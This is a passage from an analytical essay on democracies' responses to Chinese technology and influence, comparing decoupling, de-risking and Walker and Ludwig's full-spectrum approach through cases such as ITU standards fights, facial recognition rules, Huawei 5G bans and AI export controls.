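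Many of the objections concerned engineering and money. European operators said they might have to replace networks before they had paid for them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocol, warned that the new networks might not work with the old ones. Another ITU group noted that delays as short as those promised were physically impossible over long distances, because light travels only about 300 kilometres in a millisecond.

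The episode supports Walker and Ludwig's view that governments need outside help, because companies and independent engineers supplied much of the opposition. It is less encouraging for human-rights groups, since the operators would have much less reason to fight a bad facial recognition standard that didn't threaten their investments.

Parts of the plan returned to the ITU in 2021 under names such as "polymorphic networking", and the DNS Research Federation's *Standards* found related proposals as late as July 2022. At the ITU's standards assembly in October 2024, some proposals would have given governments a larger role in managing internet addresses, but delegates did not adopt them, according to the Internet Society's *Defending the Internet at WTSA-24*.

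Global Partners Digital (2024), a human-rights group, also worried that the assembly would give the ITU a broad role in AI and digital identity. The final text limited the ITU's work on emerging technologies to those connected with telecommunications. The DNS Research Federation attributes these results to intense negotiation, so achieving them again requires continued participation.

Chinese organizations continue to take part in the ITU's standards work. According to the ITU, in March 2025 a China Telecom representative chaired the working party on future networks in one of the study groups that had turned down New IP. An official from China's industry ministry was a vice-chair of another working party, under a Brazilian chair.

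### Can civic groups change the standards, and would it matter?

Walker and Ludwig want civic groups to have a meaningful role in the ITU, ISO and IEC, especially on face and voice recognition, but none of these bodies makes that easy. Only governments vote in the ITU. Companies can join its standards arm, but full membership costs tens of thousands of Swiss francs a year. ISO and the IEC work through one national member per country, so a local group usually has to persuade that member first. The larger expense is probably an engineer's time, since a standard can take years of meetings.

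Wright found that civic representatives rarely attended the meetings and that the ITU revealed little about how it reached decisions. He recommends new funding and partnerships between technical experts in rich democracies and local rights or consumer groups. A group without a vote can still explain a draft to a delegation with few experts. This looks more realistic than asking every organization to send someone to Geneva.

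A good standard doesn't guarantee good conduct, however. In July 2020 the Chinese face-recognition company YITU announced that the British Standards Institution had certified its handling of personal information under an ISO and IEC privacy standard. YITU also supported police work in Xinjiang, and the *New York Times* found that a database it generated included code for identifying Uyghurs in surveillance video. The certificate covered how the company managed personal data, not whether the police should be tracking an ethnic group at all. Standards can make abuse easier or harder, but someone with legal power over the police has to forbid it.

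In 2019 San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition and required approval for other surveillance technology. Walker and colleagues praise the city but describe a weaker rule, under which agencies could use facial recognition after formal review, approval and public disclosure. Before anyone installed cameras in Ecuador, a similar review could have raised the question of who would see the footage. Voters can weaken such rules, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy on it within a year.

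The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Act also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. These rules apply to French and Chinese systems alike and, unlike technical standards, they bind the user.

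### Which suppliers need checking?

Walker and Ludwig say little about supply chains. Hoffman makes the most detailed proposal. She wants think tanks, cybersecurity companies and democratic governments to spend several years building a public database of technology supply chains and the risks in their products. A property developer or small business could then check a camera before buying it. She also wants investment in alternatives, including face-recognition methods that protect privacy and due process.

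Such a database would help buyers who care about the answer, if someone paid to keep it current. Its value would also depend on which companies it covered. Hoffman objects to "country-agnostic" policies because governments have different intentions, and Beijing's power over Chinese companies is a good reason to look at them closely. But firms from democracies also sell surveillance technology. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. He did not measure the size of the sales. Walker and colleagues cite his study for Huawei's projects in European cities but leave out the American figure, although they do say that Western researchers and firms helped make Chinese surveillance possible.

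A single surveillance system can have suppliers in both authoritarian and democratic countries. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan's new internet firewall came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. An earlier version came from Sandvine, a Canadian company. A buyer or campaigner who looked only for Chinese companies would have missed three of these four suppliers. The EU's AI Act does not stop a European company from selling a system outside the EU that it could not sell within it.

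## How does this differ from decoupling from China?

Decoupling means deliberately cutting economic and technological ties with a rival country, across the board or in whole sectors. De-risking means cutting or limiting only the dangerous ties and keeping the rest. Walker and Ludwig take no position on either in their 2021 report. They recommend ways for institutions to handle their ties with autocracies, so any comparison has to start from those recommendations and from what Walker has said elsewhere.

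### What supporters of each policy asked for

In February 2021 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, published a plan to decouple "key strategic sectors" of the American economy from China. In his office's *Cotton Presents Strategy to Navigate U.S.-China Relationship* (2021), he called the economy "far too entangled" with China's and said this entanglement gave the Communist Party leverage over American government and industry.

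Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative in the first Trump administration, made a broader case to a House committee in May 2023. In *The United States Needs to Strategically Decouple from China* (2023), he argued that the United States could not keep financing China's geopolitical rise. He wanted more tariffs until trade balanced, and a near-ban on American investment in China. But he agreed that ending all economic relations was not feasible, according to the trade newsletter WTTL's account of the hearing, *Gallagher Committee Commandeers Prime Time*.

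Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularized "de-risking" as the alternative to decoupling in a speech in Brussels on March 30, 2023. She said decoupling was neither viable nor in Europe's interest. The G7 leaders adopted similar language that May.

A "strategic" decoupler and a strict de-risker might make the same decisions, such as banning Chinese telecoms equipment while still buying Chinese toys. But Lighthizer treats the trade deficit itself as a problem because he thinks the money strengthens a hostile state, whereas von der Leyen would restrict trade only if someone could identify a particular danger.

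### What Walker has said about cutting ties

Walker addressed the question most directly two years before the report, in *China's Foreign Influence and Sharp Power Strategy*, his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee on May 16, 2019. He rejected "a simple choice of either shunning or engaging China", which was already deeply integrated into the international system, and wanted democracies to rethink how they engaged with it instead. He also said they had concentrated on trade and military matters, which deserved attention, but had left much of Beijing's other activity unanswered.

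In January 2020 Walker and colleagues complained that democracies had engaged China "unconditionally" rather than in a principled way. In *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, Walker later described the mistake as letting authoritarian governments "set the terms of engagement".

"Unconditionally" is a little too strong. In May 1993 President Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal trade terms conditional on human rights progress. There was little progress, and American companies feared for their business in China, so a year later he renewed the terms anyway and dropped the link. The United States had set the condition on principle, then decided that enforcing it would do too much harm to business. This is a harder problem for Walker than a failure to set conditions, because a condition has little force if the other side expects you to stay engaged regardless.

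In *China's Sharp Power and its Threat to Democracy*, Walker (2022) came closer to the decouplers' diagnosis, writing that economic interdependence had offered "fertile grounds for strategic corruption". He wanted local networks of experts, common technology standards among democracies and less secrecy around deals, but he did not call for less trade.

Walker came closest to endorsing exclusion in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), recorded on February 20. The host, Elizabeth Economy, asked about the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign to persuade other countries to keep Huawei and similar suppliers out of their networks. Walker said such efforts needed to be stepped up. He also warned about governments that become "technologically and economically dependent on Beijing", a dependence that Cotton and Lighthizer also fear.

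When Walker spoke on Democracy Paradox of "rightsizing the relationships or cutting them where necessary," he was talking about Confucius Institutes, so the remark does not commit him to cutting trade. In the same interview, he cited progress on investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign purchases and can block them.

Investment screening can serve both approaches. The European Union's 2019 rules let governments consider whether a purchase would affect critical infrastructure, the supply of essential goods, or the freedom and pluralism of the media. Chinese bids for a port and for a newspaper can therefore go through the same review for different reasons.

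### How the three approaches compare

| | Full-spectrum response | Decoupling | De-risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Lost free expression and weakened institutions | Dependence on a hostile state, and help for its industry and military | Dependence in a few critical areas |
| Who acts | Institutions with foreign ties; government for covert or coercive interference | Mainly national governments | Governments and the EU, with companies |
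| Instruments | Disclosure, shared standards, expertise, refusal | Tariffs, bans, export and investment controls | Screening, narrow controls, extra suppliers |
| Reason to end a tie | It compromises the institution or its principles | It belongs to a strategic sector or strengthens China | It creates a specific danger |
| Cost accepted | Lost grants, contracts and market access | Higher prices, lost trade, retaliation | Paying for spare capacity and costlier suppliers |

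Walker and Ludwig ask institutions to let democratic norms of accountability and human rights guide their decisions about authoritarian partners, and to keep reassessing their responses as those partners adapt. This gives a dean the right questions to ask, but Walker and Ludwig never state an exact test for ending ties with a partner, so two honest deans could reach different answers.

Decoupling and the full-spectrum response often address overlapping harms. In his 2019 testimony, Walker described a deal that gave the Chinese military a fifty-year lease to build and operate a ground-based space station in Patagonia, in southern Argentina. A supporter of decoupling would worry about what the Chinese military could do there. Walker objected mainly to how Argentina made the deal, which gave its government no way to inspect the site. The country's congress opened an investigation after reporters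 revealed the terms. Better oversight might have satisfied Walker even if China kept a useful military facility.

The two approaches also overlap on who should act. *Winning the New Cold War* (2023), a plan from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, calls for a whole-of-society effort and criticizes Hollywood and sports leagues for censoring critics of China, much as Walker and Ludwig do. But it relies far more on compulsion. It would have the federal government ban every Confucius Institute and push companies in critical industries to leave China, with sanctions for some that refused. Walker and Ludwig would have universities agree on shared guidelines and make their own decisions about the institutes.

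Kevin Roberts, Heritage's president, concedes in the foreword that the United States cannot count on its allies to isolate China as they isolated the Soviet Union, because China is the largest trading partner of many of them. Broad tariffs that also hit allies can make this worse. When Kempf asked in the 2026 interview whether American trade policy was pushing Canada and India towards Beijing, Walker said that driving natural allies away was not in the interest of US security. He sees unity among democracies as the basic answer to divide-and-conquer tactics, so a policy that hurts China but splits them could fail by his standard.

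### A city chooses its cameras

An imaginary city has two bids for a camera network. A Chinese company offers a cheap system with a loan from a state bank, and its engineers would maintain the software from China. A company from a democracy charges more. Both systems would send footage to the local police and, on request, to the national intelligence agency.

A decoupler would turn down the Chinese bid because of where it came from, but could accept the bid from a democracy. Someone following Walker and Ludwig would probably turn down the Chinese bid too, because the city could not tell what the engineers did with their access. But she would also object to the other bid until the law limited what the intelligence agency could see.

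Now suppose the Chinese company offers only the cameras, and local staff would run them on a closed network and keep the recordings in the city. A de-risker might accept this for a shopping street but refuse it beside an army base. A strict decoupler would refuse it in both places, because the sale would support China's surveillance industry and leave the city dependent on Chinese spare parts.

The full-spectrum answer depends on which principle the city applies. If it cares only about its own residents' privacy, the closed network may be good enough. If it also considers what the supplier does elsewhere, it could reject a company that helps the police track Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The US government restricted American exports to Hikvision and Dahua, two of the largest Chinese camera makers, for that reason in October 2019. Export restrictions are also a tool of decoupling, but here the government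 used them to enforce a human-rights test.

Conditions also require repeated checks. A camera that passes inspection in March can receive new software in April, and even a closed network needs security fixes that somebody has to check. A large city may have the staff for this, but a small one may find it cheaper to follow a ban than to enforce a contract full of conditions, provided it can afford the other supplier.

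### How conditions turned into bans on 5G suppliers

Britain tried hard to manage the risks of Huawei's equipment by setting conditions on its use. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's equipment and code for security flaws. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by British cybersecurity officials oversaw it. In 2019 the board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, although the officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the country's 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%.

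The compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. In July the government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that their decisions that year would together cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years.

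So conditional engagement can end in exclusion even when no one has caught the supplier spying. In this case, the final trigger was another country's attempt to cut the supplier off.

Australia, which Walker most often holds up as a model, reached a ban by a shorter route. In August 2018 its government told mobile operators that they might fail to protect their networks if they used suppliers likely to face "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named neither China nor Huawei, but Huawei understood that it could not sell 5G equipment in Australia. Although any supplier could formally meet the condition, a Chinese company could not do so in practice unless Chinese law changed.

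### Can a condition bind a company that must obey Beijing?

Supporters of decoupling would say that Australia's rule proves their point. Like Hoffman, Heritage argues that Chinese law puts every Chinese company at the party's disposal, including for "intelligence requests". If that is right, no wording in a contract can protect a customer's data.

This argument is strong for products that give the supplier continuing access to sensitive data, and Walker and Ludwig could accept it without contradicting their principles. A university or city should not rely on a condition it can't verify. But the argument covers much less than China's whole economy. A company that sells bicycles has little sensitive data to hand over, and the same is true of a historian who shares citations with a colleague in Nanjing. Intelligence laws also can't be used to predict whether an American film studio will cut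 a scene to please a censor, which depends more on the studio's own rules.

A legal test need not single out China. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not give Europeans enough protection or a proper way to challenge the surveillance. The judges asked what a government could demand and whether the people affected had any remedy. A city could apply the same test to every bidder. Chinese companies would often fail, but for a reason the city could explain and apply to others.

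### What if the defence damages openness?

Nye argued in January 2018 that democracies draw much of their soft power from open civil societies, and would lose this advantage if they overreacted or copied authoritarian methods. He also argued that shutting down legitimate Chinese exchanges could backfire, since some benefit both sides. He would still act against a Confucius Institute that infringed academic freedom. This is close to Walker's position on ending ties "where necessary", but Nye puts more weight on the harm from ending too many.

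The China Initiative shows how efforts to counter Chinese espionage can put academics with links to China under suspicion. The US Department of Justice started the programme in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In several cases, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose links to China rather than of spying. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after complaints that it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

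For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, a policy meant to keep knowledge from the Chinese government gave some of the scientists who produce that knowledge a reason to leave the United States.

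Heritage wants the Justice Department to bring back the initiative and focus it on illegal Chinese police operations in the United States, whose victims are mostly Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals. Protecting those people is a good aim, but they may be slow to report threats to a department they think suspects them.

Walker and Ludwig direct their proposals at institutions and governments, not at people of particular origins. They remind companies that an authoritarian government's demands do not necessarily reflect what its citizens want. But their recommendations contain no safeguard against confusing a government with its people. A university that tells staff to examine Chinese partnerships more closely could easily end up singling out its Chinese staff. It would do better to write down which links everyone has to disclose, whatever their nationality, and to let people correct an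 honest omission before involving lawyers.

### Separation from both sides

Governments have moved towards separation since 2021, though not steadily. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Since January 2025 it has also barred some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and required notice of others. Yet in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This is conditional engagement, but the condition is a payment, unrelated to how the buyer uses the chip or treats its critics.

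In January 2026, the European Commission proposed letting the EU force high-risk suppliers out of telecoms networks. Until then, the EU had mostly relied on voluntary guidance.

China has its own controls. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals, and some foreign carmakers had to pause production for lack of magnets.

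On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

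This could make conditions harder to set. A city that wants Chinese camera software but doesn't want its footage to leave the building would ask the supplier to install the model on the city's own computers. If the model were on the final list, the supplier might need Beijing's permission to do that. The supplier could still offer the same model over the internet, but the city would then have to send its footage to a computer the supplier controls.
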